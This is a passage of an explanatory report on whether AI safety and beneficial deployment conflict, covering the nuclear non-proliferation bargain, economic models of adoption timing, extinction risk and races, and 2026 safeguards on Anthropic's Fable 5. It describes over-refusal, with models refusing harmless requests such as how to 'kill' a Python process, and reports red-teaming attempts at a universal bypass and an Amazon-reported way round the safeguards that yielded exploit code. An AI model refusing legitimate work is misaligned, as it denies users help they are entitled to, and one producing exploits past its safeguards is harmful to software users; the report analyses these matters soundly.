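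Both sides of this argument assume that AI in clinics and schools does enough good to justify using it. Aneja and Gupta criticise the UN for taking this for granted and treating limited access mainly as a deficit to overcome. They want governments to ask whether AI works in development projects, and which companies profit when it spreads. If a tool does not help patients, a country loses nothing by waiting and does not have to choose between safety and benefits.

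### The nuclear bargain

States can also combine safety and access through a deal in which a country that has a technology shares it, and the recipient accepts controls on its use in exchange. This differs from Wiaterek and Perlo's argument because the recipient need not gain anything from the controls themselves.

The best-known deal of this kind began on 8 December 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. The United States had tried to keep its nuclear knowledge secret, but the Soviet Union and Britain had built bombs anyway. Eisenhower proposed that governments give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for farming, medicine and electricity.

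The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Article II of its statute directs it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose. Under Article XII it can examine reactor designs, demand records of nuclear material and send inspectors. Nuclear lawyers call these checks "safeguards", a term AI companies use for filters and trained refusals. At first the checks covered only particular projects and supplies. The agency also never built up the large store of nuclear fuel that Eisenhower had imagined, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with customers.

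The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the exchange much broader. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Article III requires these countries to accept IAEA checks on all their peaceful nuclear material. It also forbids every party to supply them with such material, or the equipment to make it, unless the checks apply. The checks must not hamper economic or technological development. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties that can to share equipment, materials and knowledge, with due consideration for developing regions. In Article VI, all parties promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

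The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record on weapons is better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances explain part of this, since countries such as Germany and Japan have relied on American protection. The failures were serious, though. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

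Scholars disagree about whether sharing nuclear technology contributed to proliferation. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller replied in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to obtain nuclear weapons. One reason he gives is that such programmes make secret weapons work easier to detect. Fuhrmann's result matters for proposals to copy the bargain for AI because it suggests that the benefits offered in exchange for restraint can weaken that restraint.

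The benefits were real but uneven. The IAEA helped Zanzibar wipe out the tsetse fly, which spreads disease among cattle, by releasing sterilised males, and it has supported cancer treatment in many poor countries. But few poor countries have nuclear power stations. Member states must help fund inspections through the agency's regular budget, while most of the money for technical help comes from voluntary contributions. Developing countries therefore have firm obligations in return for help that depends on what donors choose to give.

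### Versions of the bargain for AI

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, proposed the closest AI equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and using measures such as export controls on advanced chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. As under the treaty, countries would gain access to technology in return for joining a system of safety rules.

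Other proposals cover one half of the bargain, either controls or shared benefits. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI called for a body like the IAEA to inspect the most advanced AI projects. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced models and make them available to countries left behind. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) says countries could share resources such as computing power and data, access to finished AI systems, or some of the financial proceeds. Sharing the proceeds carries the least risk of misuse but doesn't give recipients any knowledge of AI.

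The most prominent official plans come from Guterres, who wants a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 20 countries have also nominated centres for a UN-supported network on capacity-building. Guterres called for common safety baselines for frontier systems too, but in his speech he presented them as a separate priority and did not make money from the fund conditional on meeting them. The plan is therefore closer to development aid than to a bargain, which makes it easier for poor countries to accept but gives rich countries less reason to pay for it.

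### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear material is scarce, heavy and countable. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and inspectors can check whether that much is missing. A model's weights are a computer file. Once a developer publishes them, any country can download and use the model without accepting a bargain's conditions, and no inspector could count the copies. Suppliers therefore can't bargain with access to open-weight models, however useful the models are to a clinic. They can still withhold access to more capable closed models and the computing power to run them at scale. Chips resemble uranium more than models do, since they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones, which is why O'Keefe builds his proposal around them.

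An AI company that runs a closed model on its own computers can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas Canada could not take back its reactor after India's nuclear test. This control is an advantage for the supplier but a drawback for the recipient, because a hospital that depends on the model can lose access in a dispute that has nothing to do with safety.

AI also differs from nuclear material in who owns it. When Eisenhower spoke, American law gave the government a monopoly on nuclear material, so he could offer to share it. Private companies own today's leading American models, so a government that promised other countries access would have to buy it, persuade the companies to provide it or compel them by law. Shareholders may object to serving poor customers at a loss.

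The hardest question is who would accept controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty places the heaviest inspection duties on countries without nuclear weapons, because it aims to stop them from building any. Most developing countries are far from building a frontier model. They could promise to guard their data centres and prosecute misuse, but the danger of losing control of a new system arises first in the United States and China, which would be the suppliers. Inspecting only the recipients would therefore miss most of the risk. India has long rejected the nuclear treaty as discriminatory, and its foreign minister told the General Assembly in 2026 that each nation has a right to develop its own models, as Jahangir and Hendrix report.

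An AI bargain would therefore need obligations on suppliers, including independent tests of their own models and a promise not to cut off countries that follow the rules. The IAEA offers a small example of such a promise. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for member states that cannot get fuel on the market because of exceptional circumstances. An AI equivalent might be a capable model that several countries host together, open to any government that meets agreed safety conditions. That would answer part of Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping. Answering the rest depends on who writes the conditions. Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* argues that Global Majority governments should help shape the rules on frontier risk instead of inheriting them from AI companies or Northern institutions.

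## What do economic models say about safety, speed and benefit?

Suppose a government can allow a new technology now or wait a year for more evidence, as a health ministry might with an AI tool for reading X-rays. The technology yields a benefit of 100 in its first year and a total of 1,000 in later years. There is a 10% chance that it proves harmful. In that case the government withdraws it and never gets the 1,000, and if it deployed the technology early, it also suffers a loss, L. Waiting a year gives up the first 100 but reveals whether the technology is harmful.

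- Deploying now is worth 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × L, which is 1,000 − 0.1L.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 1,000, which is 900.

Waiting is therefore better only if L is greater than 1,000. With a loss of 2,000, for example, deploying now is worth 800.

The answer can change if the loss is reversible. If engineers can repair most of the damage and cut L from 2,000 to 500, deploying now is worth 950. The government then no longer has a reason to wait, so the safety measure brings the benefits forward by a year.

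The best choice can also change if only deployment reveals the harm. The government then learns nothing by waiting a year and faces the same decision afterwards. Deploying everywhere is better than never deploying as long as the loss, L, is below 10,000, but a trial may be better still. Suppose a tenth of the users get the technology first. The trial yields 10, causes a tenth of the loss if the technology is harmful, and reveals whether it is. The trial is worth 910 − 0.01L. With a loss of 2,000, that is 890, compared with 800 for full deployment.

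Economists and philosophers have built more elaborate models of this decision, and the results depend heavily on how large the loss is, whether anyone can undo it, and how people find out about it.

### How fast should a risky technology spread?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy over several decades. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's quality, because a more capable tool does more harm when misused.

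Let O and N be a sector's output with the old and the new technology. In slightly simplified form, the sector should switch once

N − O > μλη × [ O/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g₁) ]

The left side is what the sector gains today by switching. On the right, μ is the probability currently assigned to a disaster ever happening, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The terms in brackets are the value of what a sector loses if it cannot switch back. It loses its old output, which grows at the rate g₀, and suffers damage beyond what it still produces, which grows at g₁. The damage is δ times the sector's new output, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

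Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the new technology is safe. In the paper's numerical example, people start out believing there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, they put the chance at about 8%, and after 40 years at about 3%. The least dangerous sectors should switch to the new technology first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%.

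If the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. One reason is that the damage to sectors that cannot stop using the technology also grows faster. The other is that a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result holds only if damages are large, and in the example they are between one and five times a sector's output. Where damages are smaller than output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

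The decades in this example shouldn't guide policy, since Acemoglu and Lensman chose the damages for illustration and stress how uncertain the values are. The model's results depend just as much on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman note that early use might teach people more, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, like the trial above. They also note that faster adoption can become the best policy if regulation can prevent misuse.

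In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, with a very dangerous sector switching before a fairly safe one. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax on the technology slows adoption in every sector but cannot correct the order. A rule that bars the technology only from the most dangerous sectors, until people know more, can correct the order without delaying adoption in safer places such as hospitals.

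Regulators often know less than this rule requires. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies a regulator that cannot observe how risky developers think their systems are. In its solution, the regulator either allows immediate release or orders a controlled test, after which it releases or withdraws the system. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) assumes that the regulator doesn't even know how companies learn, and recommends a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experiments.

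### Growth against the risk of extinction

The loss in the worst case might be everyone's life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of this risk the world should accept for faster economic growth. In his simple model, AI raises consumption by a rate g for each year of use and carries a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. (Here δ is a probability, not the damage in the previous model.) The world should keep using AI until

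v = g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, v is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000.

Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk. Then g/δ is 10, and the world should use AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit no matter how much people consume.

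Jones also considers a one-time risk, which the world takes when it adopts AI. In this version, AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Years of AI use at 1% yearly risk | Total extinction risk over those years | Highest one-time risk worth taking for 10% growth | The same, if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
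| 1 | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

(The last two figures in the first row use a γ of 1.01.)

In the model, with a γ of 1 and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the world should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If the yearly risk is 2%, it should not use AI at all, because the ratio of growth to risk (g/δ) is 5, which is below the value of life (v) of 6. Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

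Longer lives change the result so much because they come from a lower chance of dying, which is what extinction risk raises. Extra consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a ceiling, a limit that doesn't apply to extra years of life. So an AI system that only makes people richer justifies very little extinction risk when γ is 2 or more, but one that cures cancer and heart disease could justify far more. However, Jones assumes that the same AI brings both the cures and the danger. If a safer, more specialised system could find the cures, most of the case for accepting the risk would disappear.

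In this model, poorer people would accept more risk because extra consumption is worth more to them. This could explain why rich and poor countries disagree over AI, even if both understand the dangers.

Jones points out that the model includes no way to make AI safer, and says that delaying until the risk has fallen may be best. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) adds safety progress during a pause to the model. After Houlden corrected a coding error in 2025, some pause was best in some cases. Growth might also help pay for safety. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), extinction risk first rises as people become richer, then falls once they devote enough research to protection.

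### What does delay cost, and whom?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known arguments for both speed and safety. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that every second of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of potential lives, but that safety still matters far more than speed. A civilisation that survives could last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of its future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify that delay.

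*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* replies that nobody can predict effects over such long periods, and that people would rightly reject a plan for a ruinous war that promised benefits over the next billion years. This objection is weaker when the effect is extinction, because we know without a forecast that extinction is permanent, but it is stronger against the claim that a particular delay would make extinction less likely.

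Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive today and finds a much stronger case for speed. He supposes that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) could cut death rates at every age to those of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

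That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety work reduces the risk over time, the question is how long to wait. In Bostrom's basic model, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years, by which time the risk is 19%. If it cuts the risk by 50% a year, the wait is about four years and the final risk is 3%. But if it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the formula recommends launching immediately, because too many people would die of other causes while the risk barely changed.

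Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore recommends moving quickly until such a system exists, then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this plan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under this plan, safety tests are useful even to someone in a hurry, because developers can launch a system that keeps passing them sooner than they would have dared to without tests.

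He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come too early, push AI development towards militaries or careless states, or never end. Computing power could also build up during a pause and make later progress more abrupt. He sees fewer of these dangers when a leading company pauses by itself, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this analysis leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts that most people would accept a serious risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life, and argues that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that other factors also affect which timeline is best overall.

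Bostrom says in a footnote that x could also be the expected share of people who die. The same formula would then justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would accept this, so average life expectancy cannot be all that matters, even if only living people count.

Much of the difference between Bostrom's two papers comes from the choice of whose lives to count, which no experiment can settle. But some of the disagreement over delay is factual. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching against other dangers to humanity. On this approach, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work raises the odds of survival by more than a year of other dangers lowers them. Risks of a few percent could then be worth taking even for humanity as a whole.

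Ordinary medical progress also affects how much people would lose by waiting. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, a 50-year delay might make sense, because most people alive today could still expect to see the launch. Using today's AI to develop better medicines could therefore make it easier to accept a delay in launching more dangerous systems.

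### Races

Nobody controls the timing alone, and competition can push developers to take risks they would reject if they decided together. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race between n teams, such as companies or states. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team also has a level of enmity, e, towards the others. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

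A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also runs more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. If the teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, these effects balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to one half, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

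Benefit-sharing could therefore increase safety as well as access. If competitors in a race expect a good share of the winner's gains even if they lose, losing hurts them less and they have less reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects, shared technology and common aims. But competitors would have to believe the promise to share while the race was still going on, which is difficult for states that distrust each other.

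More information makes the race more dangerous in this model. In the example with two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, and stays at two thirds if they also learn each other's. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that public information is less risky overall than private information. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, although those who discover that they are close cut safety drastically. Races in its model are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win.

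### When cheaper safety does not reduce risk

In a model built by Robert Trager, a political scientist, and four co-authors, research that makes safety easier to achieve can fail to make an AI race less dangerous. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* attributes this to risk compensation, in which people take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Risk compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit of seatbelts and bicycle helmets, but it can cancel all the benefit of safety research when companies compete, because they use the extra safety to build more powerful systems and get ahead of their rivals.

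In a simple invented example, a company chooses the performance of its system, p, and the chance of a disaster is p/k, where k is the quality of safety knowledge. The company wants high performance without a disaster, so it maximises p × (1 − p/k). The best choice is always p = k/2, which carries a 50% risk. When k is 10, the company chooses a performance of 5. If a breakthrough then doubles k to 20, keeping the old system would cut the risk to 25%, but the company doubles performance to 10 and the risk stays at 50%.

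The breakthrough has still doubled performance. Safety research can thus make AI more capable without making the world safer, and whether the public benefits from the extra performance depends on what the company builds with it.

Risk does fall when companies cannot turn safety into performance. Suppose nobody in the example can build a system that performs above 8. When k is 20, the company stops at 8 and runs a 40% risk. Doubling k again, to 40, halves the risk to 20%. Modeling Cooperation therefore suggests that safety research may be most useful where companies are careless, since they are already building the most powerful systems they can. More careful companies can respond to a small improvement by taking more risk.

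A regulator can create a similar limit. If the law allows a risk of at most 25%, the company can reach a performance of 2.5 when k is 10, and 5 when k is 20. The company can then build a more powerful system only by improving its safety knowledge, so it has a strong reason to pay for the research. This works only if the regulator can measure the risk, which is much harder for a frontier model than for a car.

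### Customers who care about safety

All of these models leave out customers who refuse to buy an unsafe product, so they cannot test the claim that safety causes more use. A standard economic argument can show when to expect it. Suppose a diagnostic tool is worth 10 a year to a hospital, and a serious error costs the hospital 100. If the yearly chance of an error is 12%, the expected loss is 12 and no hospital buys the tool. If the company spends 2 per hospital on tests and repairs that cut the chance to 4%, the expected loss falls to 4 and the tool is worth 6 to the hospital. The company can sell it for 5 and make a profit of 3, and patients get a tool that no hospital would otherwise have bought.

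Now suppose hospitals cannot tell tested tools from untested ones and think that half are tested. They expect an error rate of 8% and will pay only 2. A careful company then earns nothing after paying for its tests, while a careless one keeps the full 2. Careful companies leave the market, hospitals notice that the remaining tools are worse, and eventually they stop buying. George Akerlof described this process for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). A trustworthy certificate can prevent it, in which case a safety rule increases deployment. Data are needed to determine how strongly real buyers respond to safety.

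The argument also requires that the buyer suffers the harm. If the danger is that a stranger will use the same model to make a weapon, the hospital loses nothing and will pay as much for an unsafe model as for a safe one.

### When theory predicts each result

In these models, safety and beneficial deployment are complementary when users bear the harm themselves and can check how safe a product is. They are also complementary when a test can clear a good system quickly, or when a safeguard makes harm smaller or easier to reverse, which removes a reason to wait. In a race, sharing the benefits reduces the pressure to skimp on safety. Where a regulator can enforce a limit on risk, safety research becomes the way to build more useful systems.

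Economic models predict a trade-off when harm is permanent and can be discovered only by waiting, because waiting delays the benefits. The trade-off is greatest for people who may die before a safer system is available. A company also faces a trade-off when the harm falls on people other than its customers, because it has to pay for safety that its customers do not value. The pressure to spend less on safety is greatest when a small lead over rivals is enough to win.

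## What do safeguards and access limits cost legitimate users?

Economists usually measure the burden of AI safety as delay or money spent on tests. Users also lose out when a safeguard blocks a harmless request, or when a company or government denies them any access to a model. Both happened to users of Anthropic's most capable models in 2026. The evidence covers only Anthropic's models over about seven months, and many of the figures come from the company itself.

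### What happens to a flagged request

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has strict safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is available only to vetted organisations.

A safety classifier (a smaller AI system) checks each message to Fable 5. If it finds nothing dangerous, Fable 5 answers, and the classifier checks the answer too. If it flags something, Anthropic's apps usually fall back to a less capable model and tell the user. Companies that build their own software on Fable 5 get no answer in these cases unless they have set up a fallback. The classifier also reads files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains.

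Anthropic trains the classifier on examples based on written rules about what to allow. It deliberately makes the classifier flag some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only material unlikely to do harm.

At launch the filter covered almost all of biology and chemistry. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain this was enough. In one test Anthropic describes, its new models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. They did better than AI models built for work on proteins, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

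Medicine and poisons also overlap in older science. Anthropic points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply. A filter that blocked every question about toxins would have hindered that work.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks (when Fable 5 passes a question to the weaker Claude Opus 5) fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give doctors more support. It still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. The update therefore helped students and patients far more than it helped drug developers.

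Fable 5.1 followed in September with a looser filter for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of this drop came from a new policy that let the public model look for software flaws, though not write programs that exploit them. So the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 has a wider safety margin than Opus 5 and that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger.

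### Who runs into the filter?

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The newsletter *The Batch* collected higher figures from outside testers in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

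All four figures can be right because they have different denominators. A lawyer might use Fable 5 for months without a fallback, while a biologist would have had one in almost every session. An average over all sessions therefore understates the loss to beneficial deployment, since health and science are two of the main areas where people hope AI will benefit the public.

The loss also depends on how good the weaker model is. Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Claude Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, which dropped Fable 5 from second place to 94th. A company whose software had no fallback would have noticed the refusals immediately, but a student using the app would hardly have noticed a difference, because Opus 4.8 correctly answered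 about 38% of the questions in Fable 5's place.

Falling back to a weaker model helps less when the task is too hard for that model. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The tasks differed between the two groups, so the switch may not explain the whole gap. But people doing the most difficult work would plausibly lose the most from being switched.

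Anthropic also required all users to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many messages. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to carry out its verified evaluation because it didn't want to hand over its secret questions. Anthropic has since offered eligible business customers a way to avoid this storage. It also charges for some biology requests that it blocks before answering. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks more expensive, but honest users pay it too.

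### One hostile request in 100,000

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate users when attackers are rare. Suppose users send 10 million biology questions, of which 100 are hostile. A filter with a false-positive rate of 2% blocks about 200,000 legitimate questions. If it also blocks 95 of the hostile ones, about one blocked question in 2,100 is hostile.

An 85% cut in false positives would unblock 170,000 legitimate questions and leave 30,000 blocked. If the new filter still stops 95 hostile questions, users gain with no loss of safety. If it stops only 90, five more hostile questions get answered, or one for every 34,000 legitimate questions unblocked.

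Suppose also that each freed question is worth $1 to the person who asks it. The looser filter is then better if an extra hostile question does less than $34,000 of damage on average. If one in 10,000 such questions led to an epidemic that cost $1 trillion, the average damage would be $100 million, and the stricter filter would be far better. If only one in 100 million did, the average damage would be $10,000, and the looser filter would be better. Nobody can measure such small probabilities, so careful people can disagree about whether the same filter is too strict.

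Anthropic did not give a miss rate for its August update. It said only that it had verified the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research (work that could help or harm). Without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive one. The company's description suggests that most of it came from better training, since it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules instead of simply lowering its sensitivity.

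More public evidence exists about deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards. Before the June launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks no one can make a model completely resistant to bypasses.

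### From the alignment tax to over-refusal

Researchers worried about lost usefulness long before these filters existed. They called it the "alignment tax", the performance a model loses when its developer trains it to behave as people intend. If the loss is large, developers in a race have a reason to skip the training, much as formal models of safety and performance predict.

The early evidence was encouraging. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people compare pairs of answers and trained models to produce the kind they preferred. Human judges liked one trained model's answers better than those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The trained models did worse on some standard language tests, but mixing ordinary text back into the training removed most of that loss. The same year, Yuntao Bai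 and colleagues at Anthropic found that similar training hurt small models on standard tests but not large ones.

Safety researchers had developed much of this method, and it helped turn rambling language models into chatbots that ordinary people could use. It is one of the clearest cases of safety work increasing use. However, it mainly addressed malfunction, where a model doesn't do what its user wants. A model that follows instructions well will also follow a criminal's, so developers trained models to refuse some requests.

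That training produced over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A standard example is refusing to tell a programmer how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program. *OR-Bench*, which Justin Cui and colleagues presented in 2025, measured the problem across 32 models with a large set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Models that rejected more of the truly toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. This is good evidence of a trade-off among the models companies had built, but it can't show that a better method would face the same one.

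Some newer methods have improved both safety and helpfulness. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to judge whether their answer would be safe, instead of guessing whether the user was malicious. A model can then explain the general principle behind a dangerous process and leave out the details. They found that this made the models safer on dual-use questions and more helpful. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), by Jingyu Zhang and colleagues, trains a second model to suggest improvements to unsafe or overcautious answers. Unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on one test, and refusals of harmless prompts fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on another.

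Tiansheng Huang and colleagues reported in *Safety Tax* (2025) that models trained for step-by-step reasoning became less accurate after learning to refuse harmful requests.

Filters have also improved. Anthropic's first paper on its "constitutional classifiers", in early 2025, reported that the classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. A version published in January 2026 refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed much less computing power. At that rate, it would block about 5,000 questions in the example of 10 million.

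Fable 5 blocked nearly all of biology five months later because Anthropic had decided to guard a far wider range of questions than the earlier classifiers, which covered a narrow range of weapons questions. Better training can teach a classifier to tell a question about cell division from one about weapons, but it can't do much when a vaccine researcher and an attacker need the same answer. For those questions, developers have turned to restricting who may ask.

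### Giving defenders a head start

Trusted access began on a large scale with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On 7 April 2026 the company announced a programme that would let defenders use it first, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

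In the weeks before the announcement, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

The programme was at first open only to American participants, which frustrated foreign diplomats (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*). Lawmakers and others argued that keeping the findings within a small group would put smaller organisations at a disadvantage, and Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed its disclosure policy in May amid that pressure. On 2 June the company added 150 organisations, including power, water and health providers. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times story cited in SiliconANGLE's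 *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

When Anthropic announced this expansion, it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it launched Fable 5 and said its new safeguards were ready. A class of model that about 200 organisations could use became available to hundreds of millions of people. The filters that annoyed biologists also made the general release possible, at least for a company unwilling to release the model without them.

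### The shutdown of June 2026

The release lasted three days. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. The requirement covered foreign staff of American companies, including Anthropic's own. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

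Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models. An earlier version had allowed 90 days instead of 30, according to Kerry. The order avoids a licensing system, as Axios' *Scoop* points out, but the government now imposed a licence requirement on two models already in use.

It acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same flaws and all of them could reproduce the demonstration. If this is right, the models gave attackers little they could not already get, and the shutdown prevented very little harm.

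An administration official made a different argument to Axios, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. A short delay can be worthwhile if people use it to fix the systems an attacker would target. No public evidence shows how much the government fixed in that time.

Access returned in stages, and users abroad waited longest for the more powerful model.

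| Who | What they lost | When it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Public users worldwide | Fable 5, though Opus 4.8 still worked | 1 July |
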